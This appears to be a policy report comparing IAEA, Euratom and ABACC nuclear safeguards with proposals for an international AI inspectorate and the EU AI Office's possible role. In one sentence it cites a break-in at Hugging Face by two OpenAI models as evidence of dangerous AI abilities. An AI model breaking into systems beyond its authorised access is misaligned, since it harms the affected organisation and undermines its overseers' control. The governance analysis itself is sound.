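By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The agency has roughly 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, of which about €150 million goes to safeguards. That is far less than the billions that one large AI data centre can cost.

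### How inspectors follow the material

An inspection is one step in a longer process:

1. The operator of a plant divides it into areas, measures the nuclear material in each one and records everything that enters or leaves.
2. The national authority checks these records and reports them to the IAEA. In the EU, Euratom does this.
3. Inspectors visit the plant, compare the records with what they find, take their own measurements, and check the agency's seals and cameras.
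4. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with other information about the country and draw a conclusion, usually once a year.
5. If inspectors find a breach, the Director General reports it to the Board. The Board can call on the state to comply, and it reports confirmed breaches to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

The accounting depends on the form of the material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powders and liquids. Inspectors can count items, so none should be missing. Bulk material is much harder to account for because some of it sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

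For each area, the operator and the agency calculate the "material unaccounted for". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* page gives the formula, which in plain words is:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 380 kg and finds 64 kg at the end. By its records, it should have 70 kg, so 6 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb. Six kilograms is less than that, but the inspectors still need to know whether measurement error could explain the difference.

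If the standard error for the whole balance is 2 kg, a 6 kg gap is three times as large, and a plant with no missing material would almost never have one. If the standard error is 4 kg, such a plant would have a gap of 6 kg or more about one year in fifteen, so the gap is weak evidence of theft. If inspectors raised the alarm only at 8 kg, they would miss a theft of exactly 8 kg about half the time. A plant ten times as large with the same relative accuracy would have a standard error of 40 kg, or five significant quantities. The agency therefore supplements the balance with cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

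Inspectors also have to detect the diversion of nuclear material before it can be made into a bomb. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) said its goal was to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

The fourth step has become much more important since Iraq. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) describes three streams of information that analysts compare: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, satellite images and tips from other governments. The analysts' tools include a database that gathers articles, social media posts and scientific papers twice a day and ranks them by relevance. To deceive the agency, a state has to keep its false account consistent with all three streams.

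### Iran and the limits of inspection

The IAEA can report a violation but can't punish it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2015 deal that followed, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the agency had found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits.

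The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By that November the earlier Security Council resolutions were back in effect, as the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board noted. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted material. A second round of attacks began in February. The agency's verification under its NPT agreement with Iran stopped after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group. In June 2026 the agency couldn't tell its members how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026).

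The inspectors did their job for most of this period, and their findings were widely trusted. But they couldn't make the United States keep to a deal that Iran was honouring, and they couldn't keep working in a country under attack.

### The argument over an IAEA for AI

In testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported a similar agency for AI, and more official proposals for an international AI body followed in 2026.

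Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, makes one of the more careful cases for such an agency. It would know where the largest data centres are and could inspect them to check that no chips or models had gone missing. It would also audit the most powerful AI systems against minimum standards. Brundage thinks governments could agree on some of these standards, because almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easier to build. A government that knew the others were meeting the standards would have less reason to cut corners to keep up.

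Brundage also argues that chips are easier to track than nuclear material, since the most advanced ones depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, while there are nine nuclear powers. The comparison is a little uneven, because it sets companies at one point in a supply chain against countries with finished weapons. But the basic point is sound, since no country can secretly make large numbers of the best chips today, while several have secretly enriched uranium.

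Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear technology and AI are too different. A bomb needs special materials that few countries can produce and that leave measurable traces. AI is mostly software, with uses throughout society, and anyone can copy an open model. They would prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration to approve products, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change to assess the evidence.

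Their strongest point is about traces, since swabbing a data centre's walls will not reveal what its computers did last month. They are less convincing on physical bottlenecks, because training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Evidence of dangerous abilities has grown since then, including the break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models.

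In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Akash Wasil (2024) is more sympathetic to the idea but doubts that an agency could enforce much. Wasil points to the similar body for chemical weapons, which suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the ban. Stricter action needed the Security Council's approval, and Russia used its veto there to protect Syria. An AI agency that reported to the same council would have the same problem with the United States and China, which both have vetoes and together have most of the leading developers. Wasil still thinks that even an agreement that didn't last would be worth having if it gave researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI.

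Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, objects to how both sides use its history. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that the popular story, in which the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is too simple. Several early figures thought the spread was unstoppable, and creating the agency took more than a decade. Eisenhower's plan was also meant to make nuclear technology look respectable and help the United States shape the new order. A company that calls for an international agency may likewise hope to reassure the public about its product.

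Röhrlich also rejects the claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, had a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. Governments had to negotiate that line. For example, India described the nuclear device it exploded in 1974 as peaceful. The next year the agency's staff asked Spain, which hadn't yet joined the NPT, to rule out every kind of nuclear explosive in its safeguards agreement. Fischer recalls that Spain was reluctant to be the first to do so. AI inspectors would have similar disputes, perhaps over whether a model trained to find software flaws was meant for defence or attack.

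### Can inspectors count computing power?

AI chips are individual objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them as they count sealed fuel assemblies. The chips in a data centre would be simpler to account for than the material in a plutonium plant. If the records list 50,000 chips and inspectors find 47,000, then 3,000 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference.

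How the chips are used matters more. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed in practice. Reaching the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations in training, would take about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days. So the 3,000 missing chips would matter. But a data centre with 100,000 chips could do the same work in less than three days, and an inspector who counted the chips every month would find none missing.

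The threshold is also less stable than the 8 kg for plutonium. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends largely on physics, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more places, or accept that it would miss a growing number of dangerous models.

The material balance doesn't work at all for the models themselves. It works for uranium because whatever a thief takes is missing from the plant. A thief who copies a model leaves the original behind, so the opening and closing stocks still match. Inspectors would instead have to check how well the developer guards the model and look for signs that data had left the building.

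### What members would declare and what inspectors would see

Krawec went through 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The ratings below are one researcher's judgement and are not based on trials.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A public collection of model releases, research, patents, chip shipments and similar material | High |
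| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosure by developers, such as incidents and the results of adversarial tests | Medium |
| Compulsory list of all material at a plant | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The most feasible tool needs nobody's permission. The compulsory inventory gets the lowest rating because no international body has the power to demand one, although the IAEA's accounting depends on such a list. A public database would still be worth building, since outsiders exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. The Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme came to light only after scientists defected, and an AI agency would probably also learn much from employees who reported their own companies.

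Inside a data centre, inspectors could check the hardware, electricity use and security. They would need to test a model to find out what it can do, and they would need records or code to find out how the developer trained it. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, and governments may consider them military secrets too. Wasil and colleagues found a similar conflict in the talks on inspections for the treaty against biological weapons. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, partly to protect confidential business information and partly because it thought cheats could still hide their work.

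Brundage calls the remaining uncertainty a "last mile" problem. Tracking the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but tracking the thousandth largest is much harder. Inspectors might also struggle to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down research. Some dangerous changes might take only hours or minutes, so monthly visits would not catch them. Brundage suggests using trusted AI systems as auditors, but nobody yet knows how well that would work. The inspected parties would also have to trust whoever built the auditor.

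An inspectorate would have a much better chance of monitoring how large models are trained than how they are used. Training a large model looks somewhat like enriching uranium, since it needs big, expensive facilities that are hard to hide. Using a finished model looks more like work in a biology laboratory, where the same equipment serves good and bad purposes and a small room may be enough.

The IAEA also inspects mainly countries that don't have nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. The START treaties may be a closer precedent. Under them, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear weapons sites without an international agency. The treaties worked for years, but Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and then suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The last of the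 treaties expired in February 2026.

### What members would get in return

Countries accepted nuclear inspectors partly because they wanted reactors, fuel and training. The IAEA still helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. Wasil and colleagues expect that an AI agency would need to offer similar rewards.

An AI agency would find it harder to offer benefits that countries can't already get. Anyone can use a strong AI model for a small monthly fee or download a slightly weaker one for free. Poorer countries might want cheap computing power and training, and an agency could offer both. Richer countries would mainly want reliable access to the most advanced models. The US government can cut off that access, as it did with Anthropic's best models in June 2026. It could therefore offer access in exchange for inspections, much as it offered reactors in the 1950s.

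Such an offer wouldn't persuade the United States to accept inspectors, because it already has the models. It voluntarily opened some civilian reactors to inspection in the 1960s, mostly to show support for the system and help the agency test its methods. Inspecting American AI developers would put more secrets at risk than inspecting a research reactor did.

### A supplier's precedent for a buyer

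The United States could insist on IAEA inspections because other countries needed its nuclear fuel. In AI, the EU depends on foreign suppliers. It can close its market to a model, but that does nothing to make the supplier's government accept inspectors.

Europe's nearest equivalent to American uranium is ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government licenses their export, and the AI Office has no say. The machines contain American parts, and chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States already have many of these machines. The EU might use ASML to support a deal that the US government wanted, but it would struggle to force the US into one.

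The agency also needed the two superpowers to agree. The United States was willing to found it without the Soviet Union, but safeguards made little progress until Moscow began supporting them in 1963. The EU could help bring the United States and China together, but it can't replace either.

The AI Office could still copy the method of the 1963 agreement with Japan. If the Commission chose to rely on an international agency's evaluations, it could do so only for models on the agency's list and only while the agency had proper access. If the agency lost that access, as the IAEA did in Iran, the Commission would resume its own evaluations. The American government would still have to let the agency's inspectors into American companies, and the EU has nothing like reactor fuel to offer in return.

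## Euratom and ABACC: regional inspectors inside a global system

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had its own nuclear inspection system before the IAEA did. When the NPT later required Euratom's members to accept IAEA inspections, they kept their own inspectors and helped write the inspection rules for almost every other country. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, in 1991, which also works alongside the IAEA. These two cases suggest that if governments created a global AI inspectorate, a regional regulator could keep its role and influence how the new body worked.

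### Euratom's powers

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany created Euratom by treaty in 1957. Its powers applied directly to nuclear companies, without each country having to pass its own law. *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark...* (IAEA, 1973), Euratom's later agreement with the IAEA, lists the main powers in its preamble. Companies had to tell Euratom the basic design of their plants and keep operating records, and Euratom's officials could inspect the plants and punish violations. The penalties in Article 83 of the 1957 treaty range from a warning to putting a company under outside management for up to four months or taking away its nuclear material.

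Euratom checks that companies use nuclear material for the purpose they declared. The Euratom Treaty exempts material meant for defence, so France could belong to Euratom and still build nuclear weapons. According to Fischer, Euratom's safeguards began in 1958, when the IAEA "was still wrestling with the problem" of designing its own.

### Resistance to the IAEA's inspectors

George Bunn, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, described the dispute over inspections in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006). The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspections in every Euratom country except France, which already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy didn't want inspectors who might be Soviet citizens. Bunn wrote that the two countries were also unsure whether to give up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons.

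Companies worried that inspectors would leak industrial secrets, and that competitors in countries with nuclear weapons would escape inspection. In February 1972, the CIA (1972) reported that West German industrialists were still concerned that rigorous IAEA inspections would put them at a disadvantage against competitors in countries such as France. The United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA, but France and the Soviet Union made no such offer at the time.

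The first American draft of the treaty, in 1965, asked countries to help apply IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". That wording might have left inspections in Europe to Euratom. A later draft had no inspection article because the negotiators couldn't agree on one.

An official at the US arms control agency suggested a compromise in which Euratom would do the basic inspections, like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA would check its work from time to time, like outside auditors. Euratom's members couldn't agree on this either. In Geneva, Bunn and the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev kept discussing the problem on walks in the mountains, though neither had permission to change his government's position. They and a colleague from each side eventually wrote a draft, which each side reported to its own government as the other's proposal.

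The two governments presented the final wording in January 1968. Article III requires an agreement with the IAEA, so Euratom's inspections alone wouldn't be enough. But countries can make these agreements "either individually or together with other States". Timerbaev had suggested this wording so that Euratom's members could negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors. The article doesn't name Euratom.

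### European ideas in the rules for everyone

The treaty left the details of inspection to the IAEA. Five Euratom countries signed it in 1968 and 1969 but refused to ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the agency. The Soviet Union had wanted the treaty largely to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, so the treaty would have been worth much less without West Germany. This gave the Europeans a lot of leverage over the committee that wrote the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971.

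West Germany's influence is easiest to trace in the "strategic points" that limit routine inspections. At an IAEA meeting in June 1967, West Germany proposed tracking nuclear material this way. Japan, Britain and the United States were among the countries that supported the proposal, although the Americans and Canadians warned that it could restrict inspectors' access.

The model agreement also requires each country to keep its own accounts of nuclear material for the IAEA to check. The American official had suggested much the same division of work for Euratom, but here it applied to countries without a regional inspectorate. *Safeguards* (Ungerer, 1971), written by West Germany's representative in Vienna, explains that this avoided large differences between countries inside and outside a regional system.

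Other countries resented the prospect of special treatment for Europe. According to *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970), Japan wanted basically similar agreements for everyone, with the IAEA verifying the safeguards system of each state or group of states. The paper advised Australia's delegates to support Japan. Giving every country some of what Euratom wanted largely settled the matter, and Japan's own agreement later included a protocol much like Euratom's.

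The model agreement also limits how many days inspectors can routinely spend at each type of plant. Within those limits, the IAEA has to take account of how well the national or regional system works, so countries with good controls can expect fewer inspections. Euratom's members were well placed to benefit because they had already built such a system.

The United States shares the credit with the Europeans. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, writing alongside Ungerer, pointed out that his government had consistently supported a role for national systems. The IAEA didn't have the resources to keep every plant's accounts itself, but Kratzer also stressed that it had to verify them independently.

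These compromises made the treaty easier for industrial countries to accept, but they also weakened the inspections. *Negotiating Verification* (Röhrlich, 2018) describes how Kratzer wanted the agency to have as much information as possible, but the final text allows it only the minimum it needs. The negotiators even removed the definition of "verification" from the glossary. But they rejected a South African proposal to restrict inspectors to material that states had reported, so the agency kept the right to look beyond that material. However, it hardly ever used its power to demand special inspections.

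### How Euratom and the IAEA divided the work

France hadn't signed the NPT, but the other Euratom members needed its consent before they could negotiate with the IAEA. France worried that the IAEA would gain influence over Euratom's inspections in France, and asked for an exemption from those inspections. Negotiations began in November 1971 and produced a text after seven rounds. The two organisations and seven member countries, by then including Denmark and Ireland, signed the agreement, known as INFCIRC/193, in April 1973. It took effect in 1977. At the signing, the IAEA's director general said it would cover more than half the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons, according to Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*.

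A protocol sets out who does what:

| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Collects companies' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly updates | Verifies Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements |
| Plant design | Collects the information and examines it with the IAEA | Examines it with Euratom and checks it at the plant |
| Routine inspections | Plans and carries them out | Attends some and watches Euratom's inspectors where that is enough |
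| Unexpected problems | Follows up discrepancies | Can make its own checks if they are essential and urgent |
| Samples | Takes them from randomly chosen batches | Normally takes its own from the same batches |

Fischer described the IAEA's sampling as a "thin" layer on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. Suppose Euratom reports results for 100 samples and the IAEA checks 20 of them at random. If Euratom had falsified ten results, the IAEA would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If Euratom had falsified only one, the chance would be 20%. Checking only some of the results saves the IAEA a lot of work. It works well against widespread cheating, as long as Euratom can't predict which samples the IAEA will choose.

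The two organisations also agreed how many days the IAEA would normally spend at each plant. These estimates served as upper limits only while Euratom met its obligations, for example by sending its reports and carrying out its own inspections.

### Less duplication after 1992

Under the agreement, both sides were supposed to avoid unnecessary duplication, but they still duplicated much of each other's work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo's *Safeguards in the European Union* described two ways of working. At some plants IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's, and at others they worked in joint teams. One plant making fuel from plutonium and uranium took up 650 days of IAEA inspectors' time a year. The IAEA collected more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990, and Euratom probably took at least as many, though half the combined total would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video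 surveillance systems.

In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person", meaning that an inspector from either organisation could do a task for both. At many ordinary reactors, for instance, one inspector could make the quarterly visits between annual stocktakings. They also planned to share laboratories, equipment and training, and to replace some visits with cameras and other instruments.

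The IAEA's inspection effort in Euratom's countries without nuclear weapons fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Part of this drop came from the closure of two large plants rather than from the new approach. But the effort at one German fuel plant fell from 450 days to 65. The IAEA used some of the time it saved for inspections in the newly independent countries of the former Soviet Union. It also began testing some of the less labour-intensive procedures for use elsewhere, which gave Euratom another way to influence inspections outside Europe.

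Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, would accept a partnership with Euratom but would not delegate the agency's safeguards to it. The IAEA still had to get all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were nuclear rivals for decades. By the late 1980s both could enrich uranium, and neither had joined the NPT. Relations improved after military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the two countries' presidents visited each other's nuclear plants. In July 1991 the countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and to create ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials.

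ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors work for ABACC part-time and otherwise have jobs in their countries' nuclear industries. Each government names two of the four members of the commission that runs the agency. The top two officials swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year.

In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 visits to check plant designs, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The work took 543 inspector-days, most of them in Brazil, where inspectors spent months following the transfer of used fuel from a reactor into dry storage. The agency found no evidence that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments. ABACC reports that in 2025 it monitored 75 facilities and its 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections. ABACC's secretary, Marzo (2025),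 put the total since the agency began at more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced.

Friendly countries might go easy on each other's plants. An Argentine engineer could overlook a problem in Brazil and hope for the same favour at home. ABACC argues that people from the industry make more effective inspectors because they know how plants work. Rivalry between the two countries was probably a better safeguard than this expertise at first, since each had good reason to catch the other cheating. That reason has weakened as relations have improved, so outside checks matter more. Euratom's inspectors come from many countries and work for the Commission rather than the government whose plants they inspect, but they also need an outside check.

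For ABACC, that check comes from an agreement that Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991, more than three years before Argentina joined the NPT and almost seven before Brazil did. The agreement took effect in March 1994 and gives the IAEA the right to inspect all declared nuclear material in both countries. ABACC and the IAEA inspect jointly and share cameras, seals and measuring equipment, but the IAEA reaches its own conclusions.

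The IAEA has also adopted some of the tools ABACC developed, including auditing software that both agencies use. ABACC also invented a simpler way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, by trapping it in alumina pellets. The IAEA and laboratories in South America and Europe tested the method, and ABACC first used it in a routine inspection in 2024. The IAEA was still considering it for its own routine use. ABACC started too late to influence the model agreement, but even a small inspectorate can improve a global one's methods.

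### Why nuclear suppliers accepted ABACC

Argentina and Brazil had not signed the Additional Protocol, the wider inspection rules that the IAEA introduced in 1997. Brazil argued that the protocol placed extra burdens on countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers failed to disarm, and that it would be costly for Brazilian industry. Not having signed became a problem for both countries when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, considered making the protocol a condition for buying technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

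The group decides by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil are members, so it couldn't adopt the rule without them. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) noted that the group tried to satisfy them in a 2008 draft by accepting an IAEA-approved "regional arrangement" as an alternative. Only Euratom and ABACC fitted that description. In June 2011 the group's 46 governments agreed that a buyer needed an Additional Protocol "or, pending this", suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA that included a regional accounting and control arrangement.

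According to ABACC (2011), Brazil's foreign ministry presented this as recognition of the four-party agreement as an "alternative criterion" to the protocol. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich read the decision more narrowly in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*. They argued that the suppliers had accepted ABACC because of its good record, and had used the words "pending this" to express a hope that both countries would eventually sign the protocol. They also doubted that a new regional arrangement would get the same treatment.

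Jonas and colleagues have the better argument, because ABACC's inspectors check declared material, while the protocol was designed to help the IAEA find secret work. Without the protocol, the IAEA could conclude only that the two countries' declared material had stayed in peaceful use. A country with no regional inspectorate could fairly complain that Argentina and Brazil had got an easier condition, partly because they had a veto.

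### What the AI Office would need first

A global AI inspectorate could work with the AI Office much as the IAEA works with Euratom. The Office would evaluate models sold in the EU, and global inspectors would check its records and repeat a random selection of its tests. The Office's position within the European Commission need not prevent this, since the IAEA uses the work of Euratom's inspectorate, which is also part of the Commission.

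The Office would first need a record of real inspections. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the IAEA could extend its European approach to other regions only if those regions had the necessary technical capabilities and the IAEA could still reach independent conclusions. When Euratom signed the 1973 agreement, it had trained inspectors and more than a decade of experience. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it started with requests for information. Other governments will have little reason to build on its methods until it has used its powers to test several frontier models and shown that it can find problems the developers missed or hid.

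Global inspectors would also have to be able to repeat the AI Office's tests. The Office would need to record the exact version of the model, the prompts, any software tools the model could use and how the testers scored its answers. It would also have to make sure the developer kept a copy of that version. Otherwise the developer could change the model before the second test, and nobody could tell whether a different result came from the change or from a mistake by the Office.

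Some legal work would also be necessary. The 1957 treaty expressly allowed Euratom to take on safeguards duties under an agreement with an international organisation. The AI Office can't make such an agreement itself, so EU governments would have to authorise negotiations. The AI Act's provision on sharing confidential information with foreign regulators doesn't mention international organisations. In the meantime, the Commission could bring foreign testers into its evaluations by using its power to appoint independent experts. Other governments could then see how well the Office works before they had to rely on it.

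Even with all this in place, the EU would have less leverage than Euratom's members had in 1970. The NPT needed West Germany to join, while an AI agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers without the EU. Those two countries might find ABACC a more useful model, since they could inspect each other first and bring in an international body later. The EU would then have to earn influence by offering methods that both found useful.

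Washington and Beijing could also copy West Germany's position and insist that their own institutes do the basic inspections, with global inspectors checking only the results. That might make an agreement possible, but global inspectors would then need the right to visit undeclared data centres from the start. Without it, they could miss a secret training run, as the IAEA missed Iraq's weapons programme.

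## Proposals for an international AI body and the EU's part in them

ABACC could fit its inspectors into a larger system because the IAEA already existed. AI has no equivalent, but several governments and the UN have proposed one or something close to it. The proposals differ widely in what the body would do. It might write common standards, verify that companies or governments meet them, convene governments when AI reaches a dangerous level of ability, or warn its members about incidents.

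Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of existing international bodies, recommended starting from functions like these instead of asking which institution an AI body should resemble. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome, but the advice is good because politicians may cite an institution that does something quite different from what they want, as Canada's proposal shows.

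### The Call for Control

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is a joint statement that leaders published on 21 September, just before their speeches at the UN General Assembly. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
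2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The first request needs a law, because a company can't make testing mandatory for its competitors. The AI Act already requires providers to evaluate the most capable models. The second request fits the EU best, since it's the only regional organisation with binding rules on frontier models. The third is addressed to UN member states, and the EU isn't one. The EU can speak in the General Assembly but can't vote, so its 27 members would have to act for it.

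The 22 signatories are Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries. Eight of these countries belong to the EU, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others include Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so almost all the frontier developers are in non-signatory countries. The day after the statement appeared, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

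France, Britain and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, but the Commission didn't. Only five countries signed both texts, while 24 signed at least one, including every G7 member except Italy and the United States. Those 24 would be a respectable founding group for a new body, but the Paris text contains no request for one.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has the most specific proposal. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who used to run the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, tends to view AI in light of the 2008 financial crisis. When American export controls forced Anthropic to shut off its best models in June 2026, he compared reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks that had spread the crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

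In September, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and the proposed body with G7 counterparts on 22 September. Solomon said the body would evaluate AI models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

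Progress since then has been hard to see. On 23 September, reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was taking the lead, and his answer suggested it wasn't. Carney met China's president, Xi Jinping, in November. In its account of the meeting, Canada promised closer cooperation on AI governance but named no coordinating body or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). The next day, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Carney suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. By 3 December, Solomon was telling reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

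The idea has some support in Europe. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to back it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### What the Financial Stability Board does

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to watch for financial risks that could spread across borders. It replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had set up ten years earlier. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about 25 jurisdictions, along with bodies such as the IMF and the Basel Committee. The European Commission and the European Central Bank have seats. Mark Carney became its chair in 2011, according to The Logic.

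The FSB can't order anyone to do anything. Its charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations, and its members decide by consensus. They promise to apply international financial standards and to let other members review how well they do so. A review of one country usually goes like this:

1. The members choose a country and a few topics, often ones where the IMF has already found weaknesses.
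2. The country's authorities answer a questionnaire.
3. A team of officials from other members studies the answers, questions the authorities and writes a draft report.
4. A committee of FSB members discusses the draft with the country's officials.
5. The FSB publishes the report with recommendations, and the country later reports on what it has done about them.

A country that ignores the recommendations faces no penalty beyond embarrassment and perhaps some nervousness among investors.

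This has worked better than it sounds, at least for writing rules. Since 2011 the FSB has published an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, usually about 30 of them. In 2015 it agreed that by 2022 these banks should have capital and special debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, to absorb losses if they fail. A bank with €500 billion of such assets would need €90 billion, compared with €40 billion under the Basel Committee's 8% rule. Governments wrote the requirement into their own laws, and the banks raised the money.

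The rules were harder to use in an emergency. When Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the list, was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside the plan they had prepared for winding it down and arranged a takeover by UBS, with state support. A year later, the FSB's peer review advised Switzerland to give its bank supervisor more resources and stronger powers to step in early. The FSB had helped persuade Switzerland to prepare for a failing bank, but it had no say in whether the Swiss would follow their plan.

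The FSB reviews the rules and the national supervisors, who examine individual banks. A board that evaluated AI models before release, as Solomon described, would be doing direct examinations, which the FSB has never done. It would need skilled testers, secure access to unreleased models, and either a legal right to that access or the developers' consent.

A closer copy of the FSB would review how well each government tests models and enforces its rules. This would be cheaper and much easier to agree on. But in 2009 every country that joined the FSB already had bank supervisors with legal powers, while few G20 countries have a regulator for frontier AI. Canada itself has no AI law for other members to review, since its bill lapsed in 2025. For now, there would be little to review beyond the AI Office, a few American states and South Korea.

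The Financial Stability Board (FSB) already covers AI's risks to finance. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers that the cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The FSB can warn banks about AI, but biological weapons and loss of control are outside its remit.

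### The UN process and China's proposal

The UN has concentrated on evidence and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise what research shows about AI's opportunities and risks, without telling governments what to do. The Assembly approved the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026.

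Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go much further. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A year is very short by UN standards. The IAEA's founders needed almost four years to get from Eisenhower's speech to a working agency, and CORSIA took three years just to design. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

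In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate AI rules and standards and to help developing countries share in the technology. The proposal emphasised voluntary cooperation and did not provide for inspectors.

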